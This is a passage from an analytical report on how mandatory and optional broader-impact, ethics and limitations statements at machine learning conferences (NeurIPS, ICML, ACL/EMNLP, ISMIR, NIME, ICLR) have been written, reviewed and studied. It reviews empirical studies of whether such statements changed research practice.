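One researcher in the debate about the new rule, Joe Redmon, said he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its possible dangers. Redmon co-created a widely used system for detecting objects in images. He added that virtually no work on face recognition would get published if people took its effects on society seriously. Supporters of the rule hoped for decisions like this, but VentureBeat reported his in February 2020, before anyone had submitted a statement. His decision would have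 looked like a success for the requirement if he had quit a year later.

In the same article, Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher in Toronto, complained that the policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues" and thought that ethics specialists should study social impact. Deborah Raji, then at the AI Now Institute, disagreed. She argued that research now reaches products so quickly that researchers have to think about how people will use their work, and that forcing them to take the time would make them more reflective. The short statements support Grosse's prediction about quality, but they don't show whether the people who wrote them took ethics less seriously than before. There was also little published reflection to trivialise, since 98 of 100 influential earlier papers had not mentioned harm.

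Prunkl and colleagues also worried that industry researchers would play down risks to protect their employers. The data show little sign of this. Industry-only teams opted out of the statement on 7% of their papers, compared with 11% for purely academic teams, though the industry figure represents only eight papers. Statement lengths also differed little. But opt-out rates and length are poorly suited to detecting whether researchers play down risks, because a company's lawyers could approve a long statement that avoids every risk that matters to the business. About a third of all papers had authors from both universities and companies, which also makes any difference between the two harder to see.

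The requirement signalled that ethics was an afterthought because authors learned of it late, put the statement after the conclusion, and knew that a bad one couldn't get their paper rejected. Prunkl and colleagues wanted conferences to reward effort, such as by giving prizes for good statements and encouraging people to cite them. They also wanted clearer guidance and a public explanation of how reviewers would use the statements. *AI Ethics Statements* reaches a similar view of the incentives but cautions that one year, with so little guidance and warning, can't show what a requirement might achieve once authors have good examples to follow. NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist in 2021, so the rule lasted only one year.

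## NeurIPS after the requirement was withdrawn

In 2021 NeurIPS made the separate broader impact section optional and instead required authors to complete a checklist, which included the potential negative effects of their work on society. They could answer "no" and still get their paper accepted. Nine in ten accepted papers had attempted a statement under the compulsory rule, but only about a third discussed societal impact the year after.

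### What NeurIPS dropped and what it kept

The programme chairs gave their reasons in a blog post, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). From authors' feedback on the 2020 conference, a workshop on broader impacts and conversations with researchers inside and outside the NeurIPS community, they concluded that authors wanted more guidance on how to do research responsibly and more flexibility in how they wrote about it. The wish for guidance fits the survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, in which 92% of respondents wanted examples of statements.

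The checklist expanded one that NeurIPS had introduced in 2019 to make results easier to reproduce, adding questions about research ethics and societal impact. The chairs wanted authors to "think about, hopefully address, but at least document" the limitations and potential harms of their work, so they expected disclosure at a minimum and only hoped for changes to the work. For most questions, authors only had to state whether they had described or included something. Explaining an answer was optional.

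The chairs also wanted authors to think about these questions earlier, so they put the checklist in the paper template, where authors would see it while drafting. That is better than finding a required section on the day of the deadline, but still late for changing the research itself.

The 2020 section didn't count towards the page limit, but from 2021 any discussion of harm did. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra space for societal impacts. Authors could instead use it for another experiment, which would probably do more for their chances of acceptance.

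NeurIPS told reviewers to accept some "no" answers and to reward authors for being open about potential harms. This was a sensible response to the worry that openness might count against a paper, although describing possible misuse could still lead to an ethics flag.

Ethics reviewers could comment on a paper but not reject it, though the programme chairs could reject one "in extreme cases". The organisers had already turned down four papers on ethical grounds in 2020, so the bigger change was that authors could now find out what the reviewers would look for. The chairs promised to publish the criteria before the submission deadline, and *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of guidelines that a committee had written for both authors and reviewers.

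### How many papers still discussed societal impact

Liu and colleagues used a program to search the final versions of the papers accepted in 2021, including their appendices. It searched for five phrases, such as "broader impact", "societal impact" and "negative impact", and extracted the text from the first match to the next heading. It found passages in 768 papers, or 32.9%. About four-fifths of these papers had one in the main text. The median length there was 113 words, somewhat shorter than in 2020.

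The researchers read 12 of the other 1,566 papers to look for discussions that the program had missed, and found none. With a sample this small, there would be a 5% chance of finding none even if 22% of the 1,566 papers contained one. At that rate, nearly half of all papers would have discussed societal impact, still far below the figure for 2020.

| Papers | Rule at the time | What the researchers counted | Share |
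|---|---|---|---|
| 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers, 2008–2019 | None | Any mention of possible negative effects | 2% |
| All accepted NeurIPS papers, 2020 | Compulsory section | Attempts at a statement, even if it covered only benefits | 90% |
| All accepted NeurIPS papers, 2021 | Optional section, compulsory checklist | Passages with one of five phrases about impact | 33% |

None of the rows after 2019 is a count of papers that discuss harms, and no published count seems to apply one definition to both 2020 and 2021. The fall from 90% to 33% is too large for the different methods to explain, so many authors evidently wrote a section in 2020 only because they had to. It is less clear how much discussion of harm disappeared with those sections, because some of them had not mentioned harm or had only stated that there was none.

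A proper comparison would use random samples of papers from both years, with headings and dates removed, and the same people would mark whether each paper names a harm specific to that work. The samples would need a similar mix of subjects, because theorists were much more likely than others to opt out in 2020. Including papers from a similar conference whose rules stayed the same would help separate the rule's effect from the field's growing interest in ethics.

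Even that comparison would measure the effects of several changes at once. In the same year that the section became optional, NeurIPS asked authors to concentrate on negative impacts, counted the discussion towards the page limit, published ethics guidelines and added the checklist. Some authors may have addressed impacts only in the checklist, and others could reuse a statement they had written the year before.

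The 2021 figure is also much higher than the 2% from before the rule. Perhaps a year of compulsory statements left some authors in the habit of writing them. But authors still had to answer a question about harm in 2021, so that year's figure doesn't show what researchers do when they aren't asked.

### How authors described their responsibility

Liu and colleagues sorted a random 30% of the passages (231) into categories they had developed by reading 340 passages together. They wanted to know whether authors seemed to think they could do anything about harm, and whom the authors held responsible for it.

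| What authors did | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed benefits, usually alongside harms | 84 | 36% |
| Warned against using the method in the wrong setting or for the wrong purpose | 41 | 18% |
| Attributed harm to malicious users | 33 | 14% |
| Proposed a way to reduce a harm | 26 | 11% |
| Attributed harm to biased data or a flawed model that someone might feed into the method | 23 | 10% |
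| Wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact | 18 | 8% |
| Carried out a measure to reduce a harm | 5 | 2% |

(The paper prints 14% for the 23 passages about biased data or flawed models, but 23 out of 231 is 10%.)

Authors often left others to deal with the risks. Some told practitioners to take "care" or use "caution" without explaining what that would involve. Others deferred the risks to future research. A third group argued that their paper shared its risks with every other paper in the subfield. For example, a paper on clustering (sorting data into groups of similar items) acknowledged that such methods can have fairness and privacy problems but said no new harm was expected "beyond what is already known".

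One more clustering algorithm probably does make little difference, and its inventors can't solve the fairness problems of a whole subfield. But if every paper in the subfield makes the same argument, nobody has to deal with those problems. Liu and colleagues also worry that writing such passages could strengthen researchers' belief that the consequences are beyond their control. That is possible, but they studied texts, and only a study of the researchers could show whether their beliefs changed.

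The proposals for reducing harm varied in usefulness. The developers of a method intended for hospitals listed technical settings that make it harder for an attacker to recover private data. In another paper, the authors warned that people could use their algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate against them. They wrote that it "should be ensured" that nobody uses it for harmful purposes, but did not suggest how.

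The five passages that report an actual measure look like the best candidates for a level 4 effect, but the one that Liu and colleagues quote is unconvincing. It mentions the environmental harm of training large models and presents the paper's own faster algorithm as the mitigation. Researchers have many other reasons to make an algorithm faster, and these researchers may have noticed the environmental benefit only when they wrote about impact.

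### What ethics reviewers asked for

In the 2020 pilot, ethics reviewers assessed only 13 papers. Bengio and colleagues, who organised the process in 2021, set out to expand it. A single reviewer's flag was enough to send any submission to ethics reviewers. By Liu and colleagues' account, 50 papers had public ethics reviews and another 215 had reviews that stayed private because the conference had rejected the papers. The total of about 265 papers was some twenty times the number in the pilot.

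The total doesn't show how many papers were rejected on ethical grounds, since NeurIPS rejects most submissions anyway. Area chairs could also make acceptance conditional on following the ethics reviewers' advice, but they rarely did. The changes were checked before final acceptance only in those cases. The organisers described the process as "educational, not prohibitive".

Liu and colleagues analysed all 96 public reviews. About a fifth raised policy issues, such as missing information about whether an ethics board had approved research on people or animals. Most of the rest concerned bias, privacy or questionable datasets.

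The reviewers usually wanted more text. Of the 96 reviews, 64 recommended adding something and only six recommended removing something. Forty-nine asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, while 26 asked for steps towards reducing it, which could themselves be further discussion. One reviewer of a paper with no impact statement said the authors could add one to the conclusion "without substantive changes to the rest of the paper". Most of this advice would at best change how a paper framed its work.

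The six recommendations to remove something had more to do with the work itself. One reviewer wanted authors to drop or replace experiments that predicted whether people were attractive. Another objected to 80 Million Tiny Images, an image dataset that its creators had already withdrawn. The authors promised to replace it with another dataset, which would be a level 4 change. They said they had used it "simply because" a paper published at another conference had. Authors who choose a dataset for that reason are unlikely to question it in their own risk section, so an outside reader was useful here.

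Reviewers sometimes excused a paper on the same grounds as its authors. In 14 reviews, they noted that a problem was common to the whole field or subfield, and some treated this as a reason not to reject the paper. One argued that responsibility for relying on two large, established image datasets "should not be assigned to a single set of authors". Others thought the authors still had to address the problem. One of them rejected the defence that every competing method needed just as much data.

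Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and in every reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. Outside the few conditional acceptances, nobody had to confirm that authors kept these promises. The public reviews are also incomplete, because they cover every accepted paper that had an ethics review but very few rejected ones. If the worst cases were among the 215 private ones, ethics reviewers may have demanded more than these 96 reviews suggest.

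Ethics review continued at a similar scale. NeurIPS (2023) reports that reviewers flagged 474 papers in 2022, or 4.37% of submissions, and 502 in 2023, or 3.77%. It published a formal Code of Ethics in 2023. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) describes the purpose of the review as raising awareness among authors and reviewers to improve how people conduct research. The falling rate of flags could reflect such an improvement, but it could also reflect reviewers becoming more selective about what they flag.

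### The rule in 2026

The section has remained optional. NeurIPS (2025) told authors that they didn't need one but should "still consider any potential negative societal impacts", which they could discuss anywhere in the paper. The 2026 handbook repeats this almost word for word.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate section | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Impacts to consider | Positive and negative | Negative | Checklist asks about both |
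| Page limit | Doesn't apply | Applies | Applies |
| Checklist question on impact | None | Required, but authors could omit the checklist from the published paper | Required, and published with the paper |
| Rejection on ethical grounds | Possible, used four times | Possible in extreme cases | Possible in extreme cases |

The tenth of the current checklist's 16 questions asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. Authors who answer "No" or "N/A" should explain why. Under the accompanying guidelines, all authors should consider harms that could arise when people use the technology as intended and it works, when they use it as intended but it gives wrong results, and when they misuse it. Authors need to mention only direct paths to harm. Developers of a better image generator might mention deepfakes (realistic fake pictures or videos), but inventors of a general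 method for training models needn't point out that their method would also speed up the training of deepfake generators.

The eleventh question is about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. It is closer to level 5 than anything in the 2020 requirement was, because authors have to say what they have done about the release. They can still answer "N/A" if they judge the risk low.

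In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS also sets limits on the research itself. It doesn't accept work whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and authors shouldn't use a dataset that its creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise it. Like the IETF's insistence on strong authentication, these rules apply whatever authors write about risk.

The handbook is somewhat contradictory about the consequences of saying too little. A "no" on the checklist is "typically not grounds for rejection", but the description of a paper that deserves a score of 2 out of 6 includes "incompletely addressed ethical considerations". The handbook also gives the example of a paper that fails to discuss dual use, the potential for a method to be used for harm as well as good. Reviewers may ask the authors to fix this in the final version, or reject the paper and encourage them to submit it to another conference.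 In 2020, when the section was compulsory, NeurIPS promised not to reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, so a reviewer who wants to insist on a discussion of harm has more support now than then.

### What recent checklist answers contain

Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *ARA*, present an AI system that reads scientific papers and scores how easily other researchers could reproduce them. They answer "Yes" to the impact question and give a justification specific to the work. They mention the benefit to overworked reviewers and a concern about the "social contract of peer-review" as more reviewers rely on AI. But they don't mention the more immediate risk that the system could misjudge someone's paper, which is the kind of harm the guidelines ask about. The system's accuracy on three sets of test papers was only 61%.

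*ImmuVis* (Możejko, Gogolewski and colleagues, 2026) gives a much less detailed answer. The paper introduces models that analyse images of tissue and predict the levels of unmeasured proteins. The answer to the question about positive and negative impacts is again "Yes", but in the justification Możejko and colleagues write that they foresee no direct negative impacts. They do mention that the models could one day contribute to diagnosis and that the models report how uncertain their predictions are. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn that a predicted image can look plausible and be biologically wrong, which would have been a good answer to the question. For the last item on the checklist, about the use of AI in the research, both the answer and the justification are just "N/A".

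Two examples can't show which kind of answer is typical. Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology examined larger samples, but neither measured how accurate authors' own checklist answers are.

Lupșa (2025), in *Annotation Practices in Societally Impactful Machine Learning Applications*, examined 49 highly cited NeurIPS papers from 2020 onwards. A clear majority had a section with a title such as "Broader Impact", and Lupșa concluded that the practice had survived the end of the requirement. The evidence for that is thin. Fourteen of the papers date from 2020, when the section was compulsory, which raises the overall share. The rest include some of the best-known work on language models and image generators, whose authors had obvious risks to discuss. Among all papers accepted in 2021, the share was far lower. Lupșa's more useful finding is that authors often discussed effects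 on people in these sections without mentioning the data behind their models, although most described elsewhere in the paper how that data was labelled.

*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers* (Wielinga, 2026) compares how five people and an AI model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, answered the checklist questions for about 80 NeurIPS 2024 papers. The model received the papers with the authors' answers removed. On the impact question, it matched the human answers only about 65% of the time. It often answered "no" because a paper had no section with the right heading, even though people had found relevant remarks scattered through the text. The people also agreed with each other less on this question than on most others.

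A stronger model might do better, but the disagreement among people is harder to fix. A paper with one sentence about possible misuse arguably "discusses" negative impacts, so its authors can honestly answer "Yes". NeurIPS now publishes the checklist with every accepted paper, so researchers could compare thousands of these answers with the text they refer to. They would first have to decide how much discussion is enough. To find out whether the question changes research, they would also need to know what the authors had planned before reading the question.

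## Required statements at ICML and the language processing conferences

ICML began requiring an impact section for its 2024 conference, three years after NeurIPS made its own optional. In its 2023 paper guidelines, which it based on the NeurIPS checklist, ICML asked authors whether they had discussed potential negative impacts, such as disinformation or threats to privacy, but didn't ask for a separate section. It kept that question in its 2024 guidelines.

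### ICML's rule and its ready-made statement

ICML's 2026 call for papers requires a statement of the work's potential broader impact, in almost the same words as the rule that NeurIPS dropped. The statement is again outside the page limit, and ICML refers authors to a 2020 guide to writing the NeurIPS version. Position papers, which argue for a view about the field instead of reporting new results, are exempt because ICML expects the paper itself to explain the impact.

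ICML lets authors copy a two-sentence statement verbatim if the consequences of their work are "well established" ones that come with progress in the field. In it, authors state that their work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML warns them that the statement will be visible if someone later flags the paper for ethics review.

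NeurIPS also offered a standard sentence in 2020, but only for theoretical papers, and authors who used it were claiming that their work had no foreseeable consequences. ICML's condition is much easier to meet, since authors only have to judge that the consequences are already well known. Liu and colleagues found the same argument in NeurIPS statements from 2021, where some authors pointed out that their paper shared its risks with a whole subfield. ICML has in effect approved that argument in advance. The argument is reasonable for a slightly faster training method, but the consequences of face recognition are also well established, and that is a reason to discuss them.

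ICML's ethics rules narrow this exemption. In *Research Ethics*, ICML expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, data or application, and to discuss them thoughtfully. The 2025 version, *Publication Ethics*, is more specific. For example, authors who write about hiring algorithms should acknowledge the risk of discrimination, and authors who use datasets containing copyrighted material should address this in the impact statement. Taken literally, the copyright rule means that almost no one who trains a language model on web text could use the ready-made statement alone. Authors needn't fully address speculative uses of general-purpose methods.

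Enforcement depends on a reviewer or area chair noticing a problem and flagging the paper. As at NeurIPS, ethics reviewers can then comment on it, but only the programme chairs can reject it.

### What ready-made wording does to the evidence

No one appears to have published a count of how many ICML papers use the statement. A count would be fairly simple to make, because accepted papers are public and a program could search them. The program should look for a short fragment such as "specifically highlighted here", since the statement's wording has changed slightly. The version reproduced in Jessica Hullman's *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) has "none which we feel" instead of "none of which we feel", so a search for either full sentence would miss papers that use the other. The program would also have to separate papers that contain only the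 ready-made statement from those that add to it.

Official boilerplate therefore makes the rule easier to study. To count how many authors opted out at NeurIPS in 2020, researchers had to read hundreds of short statements, and some were still ambiguous. ICML authors with nothing to say can paste two standard sentences instead of inventing a remote harm, which makes their opt-outs easy to recognise. The other statements also become more informative, because their authors chose to write them when they could have used the boilerplate.

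The drawback is that an author who thought hard and found nothing new submits the same text as one who never thought about it. Counting these statements would show how many authors declined to name a consequence, but not how many never considered one.

Authors also copy text when no conference supplies it. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) examines nearly 14,000 statements about the use of AI tools in papers for ICLR and EMNLP, a language processing conference. Identical statements turned up in unrelated papers, even though ICLR authors write theirs as free text. These statements don't address harm to society, but the same copying would be a problem for any risk section. Unofficial boilerplate is harder to find than ICML's because nobody knows in advance which words to search for.

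From 2026, ICML publishes the original submission of every accepted paper alongside the final version and the reviews. Researchers will be able to check whether authors replaced the ready-made statement after a reviewer objected to it. They are unlikely to find many redesigned methods, since ICML allows changes to an accepted paper only if its "essential content" stays the same. This rule is a sensible way to keep authors from publishing work that nobody reviewed, but it means that most of the visible effects of review will be changes to how papers describe their work.

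### Limitations sections in language processing papers

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Papers at these conferences must include a section on limitations, and may include one on ethics. Authors also complete a checklist that includes a question about risks.

Benotti and Blackburn (2022) classified 90 optional ethics statements from the association's 2021 conference by whether authors mentioned who would benefit, who might be harmed if the technology worked or failed, and whether the harm would fall mainly on marginalised groups. This scheme is more useful than counting words such as "privacy", because a warning about harm is hard to act on if it doesn't identify the people at risk. But authors who write an optional section are probably more interested in ethics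 than their colleagues, so we can't infer from their statements what compulsory ones would contain.

The limitations section provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. EMNLP made it compulsory in 2022, and the association's main conference, also called ACL, followed in 2023. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,067 of these sections from the two conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 10% of papers had one before the rule. The share reached 97.8% at EMNLP in the first year and 100% by 2025. The rule clearly produced the sections, though some earlier papers presumably discussed limitations elsewhere in the text, which the study didn't count.

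EMNLP's required sections in 2022 were slightly shorter than the voluntary ones in 2021 but named more limitations, whereas critics of compulsory statements might have expected emptier sections. The median length fell from about 150 words to 138, and the average number of different limitations rose from 1.7 to 2.5. Thaeprasit and colleagues warn against treating any of these trends as effects of the rule. The 2021 figures come from the small minority of authors who chose to write a section, and research on language models was changing quickly.

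Authors mostly wrote about how far their findings applied. In papers from the main ACL conference, about 62% of the sections acknowledged a limited scope, such as testing a method only in English or only on small models. Risks of bias and unfairness appeared in about 3%, and potential misuse and broader societal risks each appeared in less than 2%. A Google AI model labelled the sections. Overall, it agreed with human coders about as well as they agreed with each other, but only three of the 150 test papers mentioned misuse, so the model's accuracy on that topic is uncertain.

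These low figures show that a compulsory limitations section is a poor substitute for a risk section, although authors could have discussed harm in an ethics section instead. Admitting that a medical system was tested on one hospital's records may help prevent harm, but a thoroughly tested method can still be useful for surveillance.

In 2025, 90 papers had a limitations section that did not state even a technical limitation. In the cases the researchers read, the authors had only proposed future work. For example, an author might write that extending the method to other languages "remains an area for future exploration" without saying that they had tested only one.

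The study also found possible signs of substantive change. When authors followed a limitation with another kind of remark, about 8% of those remarks described a step they had already taken to address it. Such remarks were particularly common after limitations involving contaminated test data, poor reproducibility or subjective ratings. However, careful researchers address these problems for ordinary scientific reasons, and may have done so long before writing the section.

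### The checklist question about risks

The language processing checklist includes the question, "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" Authors have to cite the relevant section of the paper if they answer "Yes" and explain why if they answer "No." According to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, authors had to complete the checklist for their papers to appear at the association's 2022 North American conference.

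EMNLP 2025 published the checklists of its accepted papers, so outsiders can examine the answers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected all 3,214 checklists for *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* and report that 53% of authors in the main programme dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work.

That description is too strong. The 53% appears to combine "No" with "N/A", because only 223 of the 1,809 papers in the main programme, or about 12%, answered "No". The question is whether the paper discusses risks, so "No" means that it doesn't discuss any, not that there aren't any. Some of the "N/A" answers may be reasonable, such as for a paper on the grammar of an ancient language. Others are surely evasive, but the total doesn't show how many.

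The explanations are better evidence of carelessness. About one in six authors who answered "No" on risks left the explanation blank. Across the whole checklist, 45% of the explanations for "No" answers were blank or no longer than ten words. Word count is a crude test, as Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge, because an author can give a good reason in ten words. The contradictory answers in 15.5% of the main-programme checklists are a stronger sign. Some authors said they had not used or created any datasets, code or models, then answered "Yes" to a question about how they had documented them.

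A "Yes" isn't reliable either. Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors cited their limitations section as a discussion of risks when it covered only technical matters. Authors may also have believed that "Yes" would help them. An earlier study by Magnusson and colleagues of 10,405 submissions under a previous checklist found that papers with more "Yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Better papers may have had more to report, but an author who saw that result could easily conclude that answering "Yes" helps a paper get accepted.

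Jinnath and Zhao recommend that the form reject blank explanations and that reviewers examine answers about risk more closely. Software could enforce the ban on blanks, but authors could satisfy it with a few more words. Closer review would do more to make a false "Yes" risky, but reviewers would have to do more work to compare the answers with the paper.

In a report on their 2021 ethics review, NAACL's organisers described cases where the research was sound but the authors needed to write more carefully about identity categories or disclose what they had paid crowdworkers. The organisers hoped that raising these issues would also lead researchers to consider them in future projects. This could plausibly turn a change in reporting into a change in method, since an author who has had to report low pay may decide to pay more next time. Checklist answers and limitations sections cannot confirm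 this without records of the same authors' later work.

### Optional and compulsory statements in AI music research

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined statements from two conferences with different rules. ISMIR, a conference on analysing and retrieving music by computer, gave authors an optional extra page for ethics in 2024, while NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, required a statement. The table shows the results alongside those from the language processing conferences.

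| Papers | Rule | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional ethics page | Ethics statements | 28% |
| NIME 2024 and 2025, AI-related papers | Compulsory ethics statement | Ethics statements | 98% |
| ACL and EMNLP, before the rule | Optional limitations section | Limitations sections | Under 10% |
| EMNLP 2025 | Compulsory limitations section | Limitations sections | 100% |
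| EMNLP 2025, main programme | Compulsory question about risks | "Yes" answers | About 47% |

Nearly all papers included compulsory sections, and a minority included optional ones. The EMNLP rows are the most useful comparison because the same authors faced both rules. All of them wrote the required limitations section, but fewer than half claimed to have discussed risks, where they only had to answer a question. Part of the gap must come from the subject, since every study has limitations but some have no obvious risks.

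The NIME result is weaker evidence for compulsion than it first appears. Most of the 49 statements were a single paragraph that closely followed the conference's guidelines, which cover funding, conflicts of interest, participants' consent, animal welfare and, last, anything else that helps to "ethically situate" the research. Few authors went much beyond funding and how they had recruited participants. Their answers fit the guidelines, which are mostly about how the research was conducted and hardly mention its consequences. NIME authors often discussed those consequences elsewhere in their papers, so the statements understate their interest in ethics.

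At ISMIR, 37 of the 133 papers had a statement, and 29 of those discussed ethical implications. Six of the other eight reported only that an ethics board had approved the study. The most common concerns among the 29 were copyright infringement, in 13 statements, and the loss of work for musicians and sound engineers, in eight. Only three mentioned the effect on the climate. Copyright infringement and lost work are more specific to the field than the bias and privacy warnings that dominated NeurIPS statements in 2020, perhaps because music researchers can easily picture who would lose from their work.

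Barnett and colleagues also reviewed 25 prominent papers on generating music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen had an ethics statement. Only two discussed copyright infringement, perhaps, they suggest, because companies are reluctant to mention it. That seems likely, given the legal risk of admitting in print that a model may copy songs. But Barnett and colleagues chose nine of the papers themselves, and the ISMIR papers covered a wider range of systems, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the influence of employers.

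The most useful statement in the study came from Thickstun and colleagues, who developed a model that composes music. The statement is long, at 1,576 words, but it is useful because it connects each harm to the system. Thickstun and colleagues are certain that such models can plagiarise, and cite research showing that text and image models memorise their training data. They also explain that training on mostly Western music makes the model complete pieces according to Western rules of composition. A musician could test that claim, whereas a bare warning that "the data may contain biases" is too vague to check.

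Another model's developers, the Moûsai team, collected about 50,000 songs from Spotify. They disclosed this and released the code they used, but argued in their ethics statement that the practice was exempt from copyright infringement. Barnett and colleagues object that the team defended the practice as legal without engaging with the implications of using copyrighted music. VampNet's developers trained it on hundreds of thousands of songs and wrote no ethics statement. In both cases the important decision was about data, and the developers made it well before they would have written a statement.

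Barnett and colleagues recommend that audio conferences require a page on ethics, show authors good examples, and perhaps collect the statement with the abstract, a week before the paper is due. Their NIME results give reason to doubt the first recommendation, since the statements required there mostly repeated the guidelines. Examples would probably help. An extra week might improve the writing, but it is far too short to assemble a new collection of music and retrain the model.

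### Hullman's suggestion

Hullman, who had worked on Nanayakkara's study of NeurIPS statements, wanted authors to rely less on their own impressions. She suggested that they discuss potential impacts in the related work section, which compares a paper with earlier research, and cite existing critical work. They would add their own views only where they thought the critics had missed something.

Her main reason is that authors have little incentive to be frank about the harm their work might do, and most have no training in the subject. Critics have fewer reasons to say as little as possible, and machine learning researchers already know how to find and cite relevant papers. They also know what to expect if they overlook one, but they have no idea how reviewers will judge a free-form impact statement.

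No one appears to have tested directly whether requiring citations improves these statements, but the existing evidence gives the idea some support. Thickstun and colleagues used citations to show that plagiarism was a realistic danger, and Hullman observed that most of the good examples in a well-known guide to NeurIPS statements include citations. But conscientious authors probably cite more and also think more carefully, so requiring citations from other authors might not improve their statements much.

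A reader who replied to Hullman expected it to make things worse, because authors would search for a critical paper just before the deadline and copy one another's references regardless of quality. A few early critiques would collect most of the citations while better, newer ones went unread. The reader argued that this would distort the scholarly record as well as waste time, as ordinary boilerplate does. The duplicated statements about AI use make the prediction quite believable. Hullman replied that researchers doing low-risk work could presumably still choose not to address impacts, which would reduce the problem if they did so.

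She thought an experiment could settle whether her format is easier for authors and leads to better text. Organisers could assign the two formats at random, and judges who didn't know the experiment's purpose could mark whether each discussion names a specific harm and whether its citations support the point. They should also count how often the same references recur, to test the reader's objection.

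Such an experiment would measure only the writing. Hullman thought the research itself might also change, because authors often draft the related work section early and might find a problem while they still had time to respond. But she was "less convinced that this will make much of a difference in many cases".

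## Ethics flags at ICLR and what authors changed afterwards

In a September 2026 study, Nishi and colleagues tried to find out what happens to research after someone raises an ethical objection, whereas Hullman's experiment would test only whether authors write better about harm. They traced papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and that had been rejected or withdrawn. They found later versions of 446 papers. In 83% of these, the authors had not changed the methods or procedures that had drawn the objection.

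The study covers reviewers' flags, not authors' own risk sections, so it can't show whether requiring such sections works. A flag seems to put more pressure on authors, because it comes from an outsider who is also scoring the paper. If authors seldom change a finished project after a flag, a section they write themselves will probably change it even less. But a required section could also affect choices that authors make before review, which a study of flags can't measure.

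### How ICLR reviews ethics

ICLR's own risk section is voluntary. In its 2027 author guidelines, ICLR recommends an ethics statement for work that raises questions under its Code of Ethics, for example because it involves human subjects or sensitive data. The statement can take up to a page and doesn't count towards the page limit. The only statement ICLR requires in those guidelines is one on the use of AI tools. The rule on ethics statements was the same in 2026, the last year in the study.

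ICLR requires all authors to acknowledge its code of ethics, which it last reviewed in August 2020. It presents the code as a set of principles rather than prescriptive rules, but reserves the right to reject work that violates it. Reviewers can raise a concern whether or not a paper has an ethics statement. According to the 2026 reviewer guide, ICLR asks them whether the paper might violate the code and, if so, why. The area chair then resolves the case with the programme chairs and an ethics board.

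Many flagged papers get little attention from specialists. In 2023, five ICLR programme chairs sorted 190 flagged papers. They handled the plagiarism complaints themselves, along with papers on possibly biased models that posed no immediate harm, and passed harder cases to an Ethics Committee, which discussed at least 20 papers in detail. Papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10 had priority. ICLR would not fully accept five papers until their authors addressed the committee's concerns.

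This was a sensible use of scarce experts, but the authors in the study, whose papers were rejected, may have heard only from the reviewer who flagged their paper. CSPaper's *ICLR 2025 Townhall*, a forum post about a meeting at the conference, reports that many concerns came with "no details" and that a few were false alarms.

### Tracing the rejected papers

Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, along with 185,194 public reviews. Reviewers flagged 2,498 of them for ethics concerns, though the 2021 data didn't include flags. The number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, when the conference received 19,525 valid submissions (ICLR, 2026).

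Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or list of co-authors before resubmitting, so the researchers searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, for similar titles, matching surnames and distinctive terms from the abstracts. They found 6,618 candidates and kept the 601 best matches. They read each pair of papers and confirmed that 446 pairs were versions of the same project.

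For each pair, they found the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of both versions, and put the paper in one of five categories.

| What changed in relation to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the framing, such as claims, limitations or discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent, oversight, data access or release | 14 | 3% |
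| Mainly methods, such as data, models, evaluations or experimental design | 5 | 1% |

The last three rows cover the 76 papers (17%) with substantive changes. Some authors removed identifiers from their data or changed who could obtain it. Others introduced consent or review by an institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people. Others added leakage checks, safety evaluations or new procedures for labelling data. These changes differ a lot in importance. Removing identifiers protects the people in a dataset, while a safety evaluation may only give readers more information about a system without changing it.

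In three-quarters of the 76 papers, the authors changed both the method and the release procedures. They changed only the procedures in just 14, fewer than we might expect, since a late objection should be able to change a release more easily than a method. Authors who took a concern seriously may have dealt with it thoroughly, or many of these projects may have had a general overhaul between conferences for reasons unrelated to the flag.

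### Promises during review

Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers. They chose 11 with apparent changes to the research, eight with none, and six in which the relevant practice already existed. Authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions, but left these out of the later version. Nishi and colleagues attribute this to reviewers losing leverage once a paper is rejected.

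This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't report how many of the 25 papers followed the pattern. Authors might also drop a promised paragraph for more innocent reasons, such as the page limit at the next conference.

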